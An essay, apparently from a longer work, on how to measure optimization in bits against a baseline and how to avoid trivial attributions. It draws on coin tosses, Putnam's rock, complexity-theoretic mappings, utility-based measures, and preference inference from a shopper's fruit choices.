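*Towards Measures of Optimisation* has a better answer to Baker's worry about knowledge, using the example of a robot built to tidy a room. Suppose we think the room has only a one in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. The score doesn't come from uncertainty about the robot, and it would go up if we became more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy. Anyone who distrusts counterfactuals can instead run a controlled experiment by preparing two identical messy rooms and putting the robot in only one of them.

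This seems to solve the puzzle for the robot. The outcome is improbable in the room without the robot but reliable when the robot is there. We could estimate both probabilities by repeating the experiment, so the baseline need not describe anyone's state of mind. Medical researchers make the same kind of comparison when they report how much better patients do on a drug than on a placebo.

To run the experiment, we still have to know what to remove. That's easy for a robot in a room. For the crater, we would have to decide whether to replace it with a plain or a hill. For a tree, Flint argues that no part does the optimizing, not even its DNA, so there is no part to remove. We can use a baseline that excludes the optimizer to measure how much difference something makes, but only once we have picked that thing out.

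Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* went further and claimed that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a good measure should give a higher score for getting one in the desert. The right default would do this by assigning tacos a lower probability there. But to construct that default, we must already know how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. The commenter still expected a correct default to exist, depending partly on the world and partly on the observer's model of it.

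This is too pessimistic about cases where we can experiment. We don't need a theory of optimization to find out how often people in a desert end up with tacos. But the complaint is fair when nobody can say what the comparison should be. Altair hoped to avoid this difficulty by counting a system as objectively optimized when its exact state becomes simpler to describe, as when water freezes, but he was still working through the mathematics.

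### Ranking by entropy

Despite its problems, a baseline limits one kind of triviality. Nearly every isolated system moves up the ordering "more entropy is better", but, as we saw, this counts as few bits of optimization on a baseline that treats all configurations alike.

A box holds 100 gas molecules, all in the left half behind a partition. Someone removes the partition, the gas spreads out, and we later find 45 molecules on the left and 55 on the right. We rank more even splits higher, and our baseline makes each molecule equally likely to be in either half. A split at least this even then has a probability of about 73 per cent, so the gas scores 0.46 bits. A 40–60 split would score only 0.05 bits. If we instead ranked more uneven splits higher, finding all the molecules in one half would score 99 bits.

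An exactly even split would score about 3.65 bits, but gas doesn't stay in one. In general, if a system's outcomes follow the baseline, its chance of scoring at least 10 bits is no more than 1 in 1,024, because the outcomes that score so highly have no more than that probability between them. Its average score can't exceed 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, on any ordering that we fix in advance. (If we choose the ordering after seeing the outcome, this limit doesn't apply.)

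Flint excludes the universe as a whole for a similar reason, but adds that it might be more accurate to call it an "extremely weak" optimizing system. It seems right to treat optimization as a matter of degree. The entropy ordering still fits everything, but that fit means little when compared with the baseline.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the box before anyone removed the partition, all 100 molecules are certain to be on the left. A 45–55 split then has probability zero, so the gas scores infinitely many bits for mixing.

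We might try to avoid such results by always using as the baseline what the system would actually do with all its parts in place. The gas then gets its 0.46 bits and the cap gets 0. But a reliable rocket or tidying robot also gets almost nothing, because we would already expect it to succeed. A baseline that gives the rocket and the robot high scores has to leave something out, and somebody must decide what to leave out.

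### Relative to what?

Implementation may also be relative to a choice. In *Computation in Context*, André Curtis-Trudel holds that it is relative to what he calls a labelling scheme. He grants for the sake of argument that every sufficiently complicated system implements every model under some scheme, but denies that this makes implementation trivial.

He draws a comparison with a pile of playing cards, an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The pile contains fifty-two things if we count cards and one if we count packs. With enough ingenuity we could get almost any number, by counting half-cards or thirds of cards. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because someone who asks "How many?" has usually made it clear what to count.

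A simple circuit works the same way. Suppose its output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the circuit computes "and". If we swap the labels, it computes "or". Engineers have good reason to group the voltages into high and low, because they design circuits to have two stable levels. But which level they call 1 is a convention, and some early electronic computers used the opposite convention.

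The baseline for a bottle cap depends on context in much the same way. If you are deciding whether to put the cap on, the baseline is no cap. If you are choosing between two brands, the baseline is the other brand, and the difference may be close to 0 bits. Once you have chosen the question, the vapour's behaviour determines the answer.

Curtis-Trudel may concede too much about Putnam's rock. He says that under a fixed labelling we can accurately predict that the rock will go from B to A. As we saw, that works only until 12:07. A description is informative only if its labelling is fixed and also works for states that nobody used to construct it.

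His account also shows where comparisons enter computation. We might say that a laptop sorts a long list slowly because it runs selection sort instead of the faster mergesort. This wouldn't explain the slowness if the laptop implemented both. So an explanation that appeals to computation often needs a contrast, even though the simple mapping account doesn't. An optimization score already includes one.

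Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim of relativity. They work in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, and they define agency roughly as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame made up of four choices:

- where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings
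- which causal variables to use in deciding whether it is the source of its own actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting

On Flint's definition, whether the bottle is part of an optimizing system depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system includes someone who refills the bottle whenever water escapes, the bottle returns to being full after a spill, so it counts as part of one.

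Abel and colleagues' treatment of goals is close to the triviality argument. They say we could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They also cite a standard result about inferring rewards from behaviour: any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. They conclude that we need some further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. The zero reward is the constant ordering again, which scores 0 bits on any baseline. But a baseline is another choice, and they don't include one in their list.

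They also call the choices in a frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples show. Several boundaries around a person holding a stick may be reasonable, but that doesn't make every boundary equally reasonable. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and don't formally define one. In physics, by contrast, reference frames come with rules for converting measurements, so someone on a platform can work out what a passenger on a train would measure. Similar rules exist for the circuit, where swapping the labels turns "and" into "or", and for the cap, where anyone who knows both baselines can calculate both scores.

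*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) extends the criticism to attempts to find an AI model's goals, whether by looking inside the model or by watching what it does. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

If "objectively" means without choosing anything first, then optimization probably isn't objective either, but neither is a train's speed, which has to be measured relative to something. Two people who choose different baselines for the bottle cap can still agree about how much vapour would escape without it.

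## A run of coin tosses: targets named after the result

Someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and gets HTTHTHHTHTTTHTHHTHHT. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences. If we now name this sequence as the target, no other sequence meets it, so the tosses score 20 bits. Twenty heads would score the same for the target "all heads", but most people would be more likely to examine the coin after 20 heads than after this sequence.

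"All heads" is a short description however long the run is, but to describe the other target we more or less have to list the 20 tosses, at one bit each. Its score of 20 bits therefore requires about 20 bits of description.

We need a fixed language to measure the length of a description. In a toy language, a description that starts with 0 then lists all 20 tosses, so it is 21 bits long. A description that starts with 1 has four more bits, which pick one of 16 targets agreed on beforehand. The language is a prefix-free code, meaning that no description is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. The net score is the score minus the length of the description in bits.

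| Target | Result | Score | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence, spelled out | That sequence | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| "All heads" | 20 heads | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| "The more heads the better" | 18 heads | 12.3 | 5 | 7.3 |
| "The more heads the better" | 11 heads | 1.3 | 5 | −3.7 |

### Two bounds

The limit on the gas's score applies to the tosses too. If someone fixes the ordering beforehand, the chance of scoring k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This is because the lowest-ranked outcome with such a score has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being matched or beaten, and every other outcome with such a score ranks at least as high. For example, on the ordering "the more heads the better", a score of 10 bits takes at least 18 heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 4,970, well under the limit of 1 in 1,024.

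This bound fails for targets chosen afterwards, because every sequence scores 20 bits on the target that names it. A similar bound holds for the net score, however. Let L(T) be the length of the shortest description of target T. To net k bits on T, the tosses have to score at least k + L(T) bits. The chance of that is at most 2 to the power of −(k + L(T)), because T was one of the language's targets before anyone tossed the coin. The chance that *some* target nets k bits is no more than the sum of these chances:

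$$P(\text{some target nets at least } k) \le \sum_T 2^{-(k+L(T))} = 2^{-k}\sum_T 2^{-L(T)} \le 2^{-k}$$

The last step uses the fact that the terms 2^(−L(T)) add up to at most 1 in a prefix-free code (Kraft's inequality). A random sequence of bits begins with a particular description of length L with probability 2^(−L). It can't begin with two different descriptions, because one would then be a prefix of the other. So these probabilities add up to at most 1.

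A describer can therefore look at the result, search every target the language can express, and pick the one that gives the highest score. Even then, the chance of netting 10 bits is at most 1 in 1,024.

Biologists have used a bound of this kind. Milosavljevic (1995), in *Discovering Dependencies via Algorithmic Mutual Information*, proved that a sequence is unlikely to have an encoding much shorter than its improbability under a null hypothesis would suggest. He searched a 4,000-letter piece of a human gene for pairs of 200-letter stretches in which one stretch made the other shorter to describe. He required a saving of 31 bits, about 24 of them to allow for the many possible pairs. Three pairs passed. Two matched known copies of the same repeated element, and the third shared more structure than a simple repeat. He ignored a constant in the theorem, so he regarded his significance level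 as mostly heuristic.

Both bounds assume that nobody changes the baseline after seeing the result. The opening sequence has ten tails, so it would score almost 100 bits on a baseline where the coin lands tails once in 1,000 tosses. The bound on net scores also requires the language to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the describer can invent a one-bit name for the sequence and net 19 bits. The phrase "whatever came up" doesn't count as a description, because someone who hasn't seen the tosses must be able to work out the target from its description.

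### What Putnam's labels cost

Suppose we watch a rock for 20 minutes and want it to match a machine whose successive outputs are the opening sequence, with A for heads and B for tails. Putnam's method labels the rock's state in each minute separately. The labels take 20 bits and yield only the 20 letters we put in, so we gain no information. A twenty-first minute would need another label. *Computation in Context* points out that Putnam's method uses one labelling for a machine that runs ABA and a different one for a machine that runs ABABA. For the blinking lamp, the labelling "on is A, off is B" still takes the same few bits after a million blinks.

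A labelling like "odd minutes are A" can be shorter than the mapping it stands for, because a mapping has to start from the rock's physical condition and the labelling doesn't specify which conditions occur in odd minutes. Unless we can work out the time from the rock itself, we have to list the conditions, and the list grows with every minute.

We can get around this if the rock contains a readable clock, such as a steadily falling temperature. To label a state of the rock, we read the clock, run the automaton for that many steps, and use the state it reaches. The description of this mapping stays the same length however long the run is, apart from a few bits to say when the clock started. Even for a chess program playing against itself, the description is only slightly longer than the program. Description length alone therefore doesn't capture what is wrong with Putnam's labels, because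 it measures the length of the instructions but not the work of following them.

### Mappings that do the computing

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) answers a version of the argument about a waterfall by considering how much work the translation would take. To get chess moves from a waterfall, we would have to translate a chess position into an initial state of the water, let it fall, and translate the final state back into a good move. He expects that, for any reasonable way of encoding the water's states, the translation would have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, an equally good program could do without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the claim that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess doesn't depend on an observer.

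Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they compare problems. To show that a problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time (roughly, a practical number of steps), they usually show that other problems can be translated into it. But if the translation may itself take polynomial time, every problem in the class counts as hardest, because the translator can solve the original problem without using the other one. Theorists therefore limit the translator, for instance by giving it very little working memory. Aaronson concludes that the claim "this chess computation is equivalent to that waterfall" is empty unless a translator too weak to solve either problem can establish it.

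A laptop running a chess program passes this test easily, because reading a move off the screen takes far less work than finding one. The test is less useful for small computations. Labelling the voltages in a single logic gate takes about as much work as the gate does, so a translator weak enough for the test couldn't do the labelling. Complexity theory also deals with how work grows as problems get larger, whereas chess on an ordinary board is one finite problem. Aaronson accepts this limitation but says experience shows it seldom matters.

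He also has to say which encodings are reasonable. He replies that every computational problem already assumes an encoding. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if numbers came as lists of their prime factors. That seems fair, though choosing among encodings still takes some judgement.

Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, applies the idea to Putnam's rock. By Putnam's method, step N of any machine's run could be mapped to the integer N, so a list of integers would "implement" the machine as well as a rock does. He concludes that the computation happens where somebody constructs the mapping. He adds that mapping every Turing machine this way would require solving the halting problem, that is, deciding for any program whether it ever stops. This last argument doesn't affect Putnam's theorem, which is about finite automata over a limited stretch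 of time.

One commenter objected that the mapping has no effect on the system. The popcorn in a popular version of the argument behaves the same whether or not anyone writes down a mapping, and so does a brain. The commenter seems right that it can't matter who constructed the mapping or when, but the complexity reply doesn't depend on that. The length of the shortest mapping and the work needed to apply it are facts even if nobody writes it down. Another commenter thought that ruling out some interpretations falls well short of an objective account of computation, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word.

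A third commenter suggested using a ratio to compare a one-second record of a person's nervous system with a record of a sandstorm. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that prints the nervous-system record when given the sandstorm record as input. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that prints the nervous-system record without any input, which is that record's Kolmogorov complexity. A ratio near 0 would suggest that the sand really was doing something like what the nervous system did, but the commenter expected a ratio closer to 1.

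This ratio rules out the rock's clock. A program that can read the clock still has to contain the entire chess program, so access to the rock barely shortens it. But a film of the nervous system would bring the ratio close to 0, even though a film doesn't compute what it shows.

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) avoids the problem of the film by combining simplicity with a counterfactual condition. On his account, an interpretation consists of two functions. One maps the system's physical states to the machine's states, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions in the system. Whatever would happen in the machine must correspond to something that would happen in the system. Of the interpretations that meet this condition, he prefers those with lower Kolmogorov complexity.

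Interpreting a computer with virtual memory takes a fairly complicated mapping, because the mapping must track data as the machine moves it. But the machine keeps a table of where everything is, so the mapping can use that table and needn't get longer as the program runs. A mapping that does get longer during the run therefore seems a better sign of a trivial implementation than one that is merely long. Ranking rival mappings by simplicity also doesn't settle how simple the best one has to be.

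### A score to subtract from

Optimization has an advantage here because its baseline already gives a score in bits, and we can subtract the description length from that score. An implementation claim also has a description length, but there is no score to subtract it from.

We can score an implementation by adding a baseline. If all 256 possible successor tables are equally likely for a device with four states and no inputs, the device matches an automaton and labelling fixed in advance with probability 1/256, which scores 8 bits. Choosing one of the 24 labellings afterwards subtracts about 4.6 bits, leaving about 3.4. With two inputs, the net score is about 11.4 bits. If we also choose the automaton afterwards, we must subtract the bits needed to state its table, which are another 8, or 16 with two inputs, and the net score is negative. Optimization therefore has a small advantage, because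 it already includes a baseline, whereas we have to add one to implementation and then answer the same questions about which baseline to use.

Subtracting the penalty also clarifies an exchange in the comments on Flint's essay. To address his worry about preference orderings, Flint suggested requiring a compact one, though he found this "quite dicey". A commenter replied that target sets have the same problem, since we could say that a satellite's target is every direction it might fly off in, and concluded that a target set has to be small and a utility function simple. Flint answered that simplicity isn't enough, because the simplest function is a constant one.

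They were both right, and the net score explains why. A constant function has a very short description but, like the rock in its box, scores 0. A list of every place where a satellite might end up either contains most of the possibilities and scores little, or takes a long description to write out. A target nets many bits only if it is improbable on the baseline and has a short description.

### Bits and utilities

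Bits measure how improbable a result is, not how much better it is than the alternatives. *Optimisation Measures* looks for a measure that takes both into account. It starts with a utility function, a default distribution over outcomes, and the distribution that results from an action. It then sets out six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
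- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was under the default scores 0.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes. This is called convex-linearity.

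The post adds an informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

The six formal requirements force the measure to be the gain in expected utility, expressed in some unit. Convex-linearity makes the score an average of numbers attached to the outcomes, and these averages must rank gambles in the same order as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two sets of utilities that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. Unchanged expected utility has to score 0, which fixes the zero and leaves only the unit free. The post treats this as only moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements, because the choice of unit might still turn out to be interesting.

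Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. Suppose there are eight equally likely prizes, worth £0, £1, £2, £3, £4, £5, £6 and £1,000. A certain £6 scores 2 bits, while an even chance of £1,000 or nothing averages only 1.5, although its expected value is £500. Someone who accepts whatever prize the default gives averages about 1.09 bits instead of 0. And if the £6 prize gradually rises past £1,000, its score jumps from 2 bits to 3 when it becomes the largest prize.

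The post reports a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up convex-linearity. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would achieve a result at least as good:

$$OP(q) = \min_{q'} D(q' \,\|\, p), \quad \text{where } q' \text{ has at least the expected utility of } q$$

Here p is the default distribution over outcomes, and q is the distribution the action brings about. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, calculated as the average of log₂(q′/p) when outcomes follow q′. If the action makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to the default's expected utility.

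Suppose only heads has value. Making a fair coin certain to land heads scores 1 bit, and leaving it alone scores 0. Doing each with probability 1/2 gives heads a probability of 3/4, which scores about 0.19 bits. The score is therefore not convex-linear, since a convex-linear score would be the average, 0.5 bits.

A commenter wondered why expected utility should matter. If a menial job pays more than a robbery, why should getting the job count as more optimization than getting away with the robbery? One answer in the thread was that perhaps we want to credit only useful optimization.

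Neither the requirements nor Garrabrant's proposal answers the triviality argument, because both take the utility function as given. Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to the sequence at the start of this section and 0 to every other sequence. If we treat that result as certain, it scores 20 bits on Garrabrant's measure too. We still have to subtract the bits needed to state the function.

### Altair's answer

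Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, considers the problem of fitted orderings "virtually identical" to a paradox about coins that probability theory has already resolved. Twenty heads in a row are as likely from a fair coin as any other particular sequence, yet they convince us that the coin is unfair. Altair explains this with Bayes' theorem, which specifies how evidence should change the probabilities of rival hypotheses.

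Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair. An always-heads coin is 2²⁰ times more likely than a fair one to give twenty heads, so after that run the odds are about 105 to 1 that we have one. After the mixed sequence, we could suspect a coin that was bound to produce exactly that sequence. But there are 2²⁰ such coins, one for each possible sequence. If they split the same one-in-10,000 chance equally, each gets only 1/2²⁰ of it. The evidence for our coin multiplies its odds by 2²⁰, which cancels that division and leaves the odds at about 10,000 to 1 against it.

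To go beyond intuition, he proposes treating every program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs higher prior probabilities. Someone who recognises the binary digits of pi in a run of heads and tails will stop believing the coin is fair, even though the run looked random before. This agrees with the net score, because if a target's prior is 2 to the power of minus its description length, hitting it exactly multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of the score, giving odds of 2 to the power of the net score.

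He also gives a reason why real targets should be simple. If an optimizer represents its ordering internally, the representation has to be much smaller than a full state of the system, because the optimizer is only part of that system. This reason depends on the optimizer rather than the describer, as the independence test requires. It doesn't apply to the ball in the valley, because the ball doesn't represent an ordering.

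Altair's answer works well for a single outcome on a fixed baseline. He also planned to claim that optimizing by any computable criterion lowers Kolmogorov complexity, which seems too strong. A shuffling machine takes a new pack of cards in factory order, which is easy to describe, and leaves it in an order that usually takes about 226 bits to state. The machine has done what it was built for, but the complexity of the pack's order has gone up.

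It is also unclear how to apply the method to optimization over time, so even if the paradox about coins is solved, the version about trajectories is still open. Altair's unfinished follow-up, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, asks how the analogy with coins carries over to trajectories, but it only gets as far as distinguishing orderings that have a least element from orderings that don't.

### Language and pointless targets

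A commenter asked Altair whether "compressible" means compressible relative to the entity doing the compressing. Altair replied that Kolmogorov complexity isn't relative to an entity, though it depends on the choice of universal machine, which amounts to a programming language.

The choice of language has a limited effect. Aaronson explains that the shortest programs for the same string in two universal languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, changing the language could alter the verdict on 20 tosses but would hardly affect the verdict on a million heads in a row. Aaronson makes a similar point about the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Someone whose language had "grue" but not "green" would need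 a longer sentence to say that emeralds stay green. Aaronson calls this a "small-n effect", which matters less as problems become more complicated.

However, the constant never disappears. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) ask whether some languages that are optimal in this sense are better than others. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description. Any description we find is at least as long as the shortest one, so we can prove that a target nets at least 15 bits, but we usually can't prove that no other target would net more.

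A result can also fit a simple target that nothing was aiming at. A two-headed coin nets 15 bits for "all heads" in the toy language, though nobody thinks it is aiming at heads. Even a fair coin can land heads 20 times in a row. *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions* notes that a method that inferred from such a run that the coin was fair would be at fault, even though the coin was fair. A high net score is good evidence against chance on the stated baseline, but it doesn't identify what produced the result.

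It also doesn't single out one target. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple. If so, we should expect many different orderings to rank the same simple solutions highest. Twenty heads score 20 bits for "the more heads the better", but 19 for "the fewer changes between neighbouring tosses the better", because 20 tails would do equally well. Suppose a machine lays out the coins one by one, and we turn the first to tails before it lays the second. If it optimizes for heads, the other 19 coins will still be heads, but if it optimizes for few changes, they will all be tails.

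## A shopper choosing fruit: what an ordering rules out

Turning over a coin helps us identify the machine's goal because the two candidate goals then predict different results. Choices can distinguish between a shopper's possible goals in the same way, and they can also show that she follows no consistent ordering.

Suppose a shopper has an apple and $10. She pays $1 to swap the apple for an orange, then pays another $1 to swap back. If she is following a fixed ordering, an orange with $9 ranks above an apple with $10, and an apple with $8 ranks above an orange with $9. By transitivity, an apple with $8 ranks above an apple with $10. So her choices don't fit any ordering that ranks more money above less when the fruit is the same. If she had swapped for free, she might just not care which fruit she had.

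Her two swaps fit an ordering in which she prefers less money to more. To exclude that ordering, we can ask her to hand over $2 for nothing. If she refuses, she ranks an apple with $10 above an apple with $8, and her three choices form a loop, which no strict ordering allows. Without the third choice, or an assumption that she prefers more money to less, the two swaps don't rule out a strict ordering. In general, choices between pairs can conflict with every strict ordering only if the pairs form a loop. Someone who chooses between an apple and an orange, and then between an orange and a pear, fits some strict ordering whatever she picks.

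### Offering every pair

The test becomes much stricter if we offer every pair of fruits once. With n fruits there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the shopper can take either fruit from each, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns of choice. Each strict ordering fits exactly one pattern, and no two orderings fit the same one, so n! patterns fit some ordering.

| Fruits | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Patterns that fit an ordering | Share |
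|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Most of this strictness comes from the number of loops. If we arrange ten fruits in a ring and offer the shopper only neighbouring pairs, there is only one loop. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices, only two fit no ordering, because their choices go all the way round the ring in one direction.

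If we see the shopper choose only once, taking an apple from a bowl of ten fruits, we can't tell whether she has an ordering, because any fruit she took would come first in some ordering. Likewise, any place the rock rests comes first in some ordering, so we could always say it "prefers" to stay there.

We can measure this difference in bits, using the net score from the coin tosses. Suppose the baseline is a shopper who picks at random. An ordering that matches all 45 of her choices scores 45 bits, and specifying which of the 3,628,800 orderings it is takes about 21.8 bits, so the net score is about 23.2 bits. For the single choice from the bowl, the score is 3.3 bits and naming the top fruit takes 3.3 bits, so the net score is zero.

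An ordering can't contain a loop, but implementation has no equivalent restriction, because an automaton's table can contain any responses. An engineer could build a vending machine that picks apples over oranges, oranges over pears, and pears over apples, and the machine would implement an automaton whose table lists those three responses.

### An apple when an orange was on offer

All of these counts treat an apple as the same outcome whatever else was on offer. If we count "an apple when an orange was on offer" and "an apple when a pear was on offer" as two outcomes, ten fruits become 90 outcomes, and each appears in only one pair. We can then rank the 45 the shopper chose above the 45 she rejected, so some ordering fits any pattern of choices. The net score falls to zero, because it takes 45 bits to say which outcome she chose from each pair.

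Splitting outcomes is sometimes right. The shopper who pays to swap back and forth may enjoy novelty, so that "an orange after an apple" is better for her than "an orange after an orange". This description is short and predicts that she will soon pay for a third swap.

Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, tried to say when splitting is legitimate. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. These preferences form a loop. Maurice has an explanation, though: sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we split "home" in two, his preferences become consistent. From best to worst, they are:

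1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering

Broome leaves open whether Maurice's preferences are rational. He argues that if we may always split outcomes like this, transitivity is an empty requirement, because anyone can satisfy it. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the fact that a pear was also on the shelf usually isn't.

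His target was moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. A moderate Humean can't easily accept his limit, because accepting it means judging what people prefer as well as whether their preferences fit together. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that this doesn't undermine the view. He argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice already captures everything relevant to the person choosing. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, is more critical of attempts to save transitivity and similar requirements by describing outcomes more finely.

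Mamou's reply doesn't help with optimization triviality, though it may be enough to protect decision theory. If the theory takes the list of outcomes as given, whoever writes the list still has all the freedom that caused the problem. Broome's limit removes most of that freedom, but it relies on a standard of good reasons that we can't infer from Maurice's behaviour, so it does poorly on the independence test. It also doesn't obviously apply to a thermostat, for which no preference is rational or irrational.

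We can test a split without judging anyone's reasons. Suppose two friends phone Maurice at once, one to invite him to Rome and the other to invite him mountaineering, and he can answer only one. If he answers the first, he will turn Rome down and get his best outcome. If he answers the second, he will go mountaineering, which is his third best. So the new ordering predicts that he will answer the first call, and if he doesn't, the ordering is wrong. A describer could always split again, and Maurice might well think it cowardly to have dodged the mountaineering call. But each split added to explain away a failed prediction makes the description longer.

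### Splitting outcomes and joining states

To argue that a rock implements a computation, Putnam grouped physical states that had nothing in common into a single formal state. Someone who reconciles an ordering with choices that seem to violate it does the opposite, splitting one outcome into several.

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 article "Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism", as he describes it in *Online Papers*, addresses a related problem. Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, whatever the system is made of. According to triviality arguments, such a functional description either fits any complex system or merely describes behaviour. Godfrey-Smith argues that functionalists can resist these arguments, but only by revising popular views about the "autonomy" of functional description (its independence from physical detail).

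Suppose we limit which states can be joined by requiring physical states with the same label to be physically alike. Putnam's state *a* then fails, because it groups the rock's conditions from four different minutes only to make the mapping work. But whether a system has a certain functional organization would then depend partly on which of its physical states resemble each other, a detail functionalists had hoped to ignore. The standard of resemblance would also have to be loose enough for a brain, which changes physically as it ages but may keep the same organization. And Chalmers, as we saw, doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groups.

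So to describe a computation, we need a standard for when two states are similar enough to treat as the same, and to describe preferences, we need one for when two outcomes are different enough to treat as distinct. The first standard seems a little easier to base on facts about the system. We can measure how far apart two voltages are, but to tell whether the difference between two apples matters to the shopper, we have to look at more of her choices or rely on Broome's standard of good reasons.

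### Wanting apples or failing to get oranges

Even if we fix the outcomes and the shopper is perfectly consistent, we may infer the reverse of her preferences. A shopper who always takes the apple instead of the orange may want apples and choose well, or want oranges and choose wrongly every time. The reverse of a strict ordering is also a strict ordering, so if her choices fit always picking the better fruit on one ordering, they also fit always picking the worse fruit on its reverse.

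A student who guesses the answers to 100 true-or-false questions is as unlikely to get them all wrong as to get them all right. We would therefore suspect that a student who scored zero knew the answers.

This is a problem when we want to know what the shopper prefers, rather than how well she pursues it. An optimization attribution that states its ordering avoids the problem, because Yudkowsky's formula usually gives an ordering and its reverse different scores.

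Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that fixes what the person does in every situation. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

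Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy π. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. They assume we already know the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The counterfactual condition that was hard for Putnam's rock to meet therefore doesn't rule out any reward function here.

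Suppose a shopper takes apples over oranges except when the orange is at eye level. At least five pairs explain everything she does:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Apples | Well, except that eye-level fruit tempts her |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| To avoid apples | Badly, except that eye-level fruit tempts her into getting it right |

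Most people would accept the first row. The middle three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and the last reverses both the planner and the reward of the first. They define the reversed planner −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If we reverse the reward as well, the two minus signs cancel, so the policy stays the same.

Favoring simpler explanations gives a sensible pair at most a small advantage over the degenerate pairs or its own reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair compatible with the shopper's policy, a short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything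 else. If these instructions add at most c bits, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Adding two minus signs to a pair is also a short instruction, so a sensible pair and its reverse differ by at most c bits too. The result requires a language in which these instructions are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could invent a language in which they aren't.

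A consistent shopper's choices have a short description, unlike the coin tosses, where description length exposed a target that somebody had named after seeing the result. A program can generate all 45 choices from an ordering that takes about 22 bits to state. The explanation "she wants to make exactly these choices" is also short, because it can use the same program. Description length can show that the 45 choices are no accident, but we can't use it to decide which of several equally short explanations is true.

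Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible pairs are *more* complex than degenerate ones. A sensible account of human choices has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They present this as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. The conjecture looks less convincing for a shopper whose only weakness is for fruit at eye level, but the result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on it.

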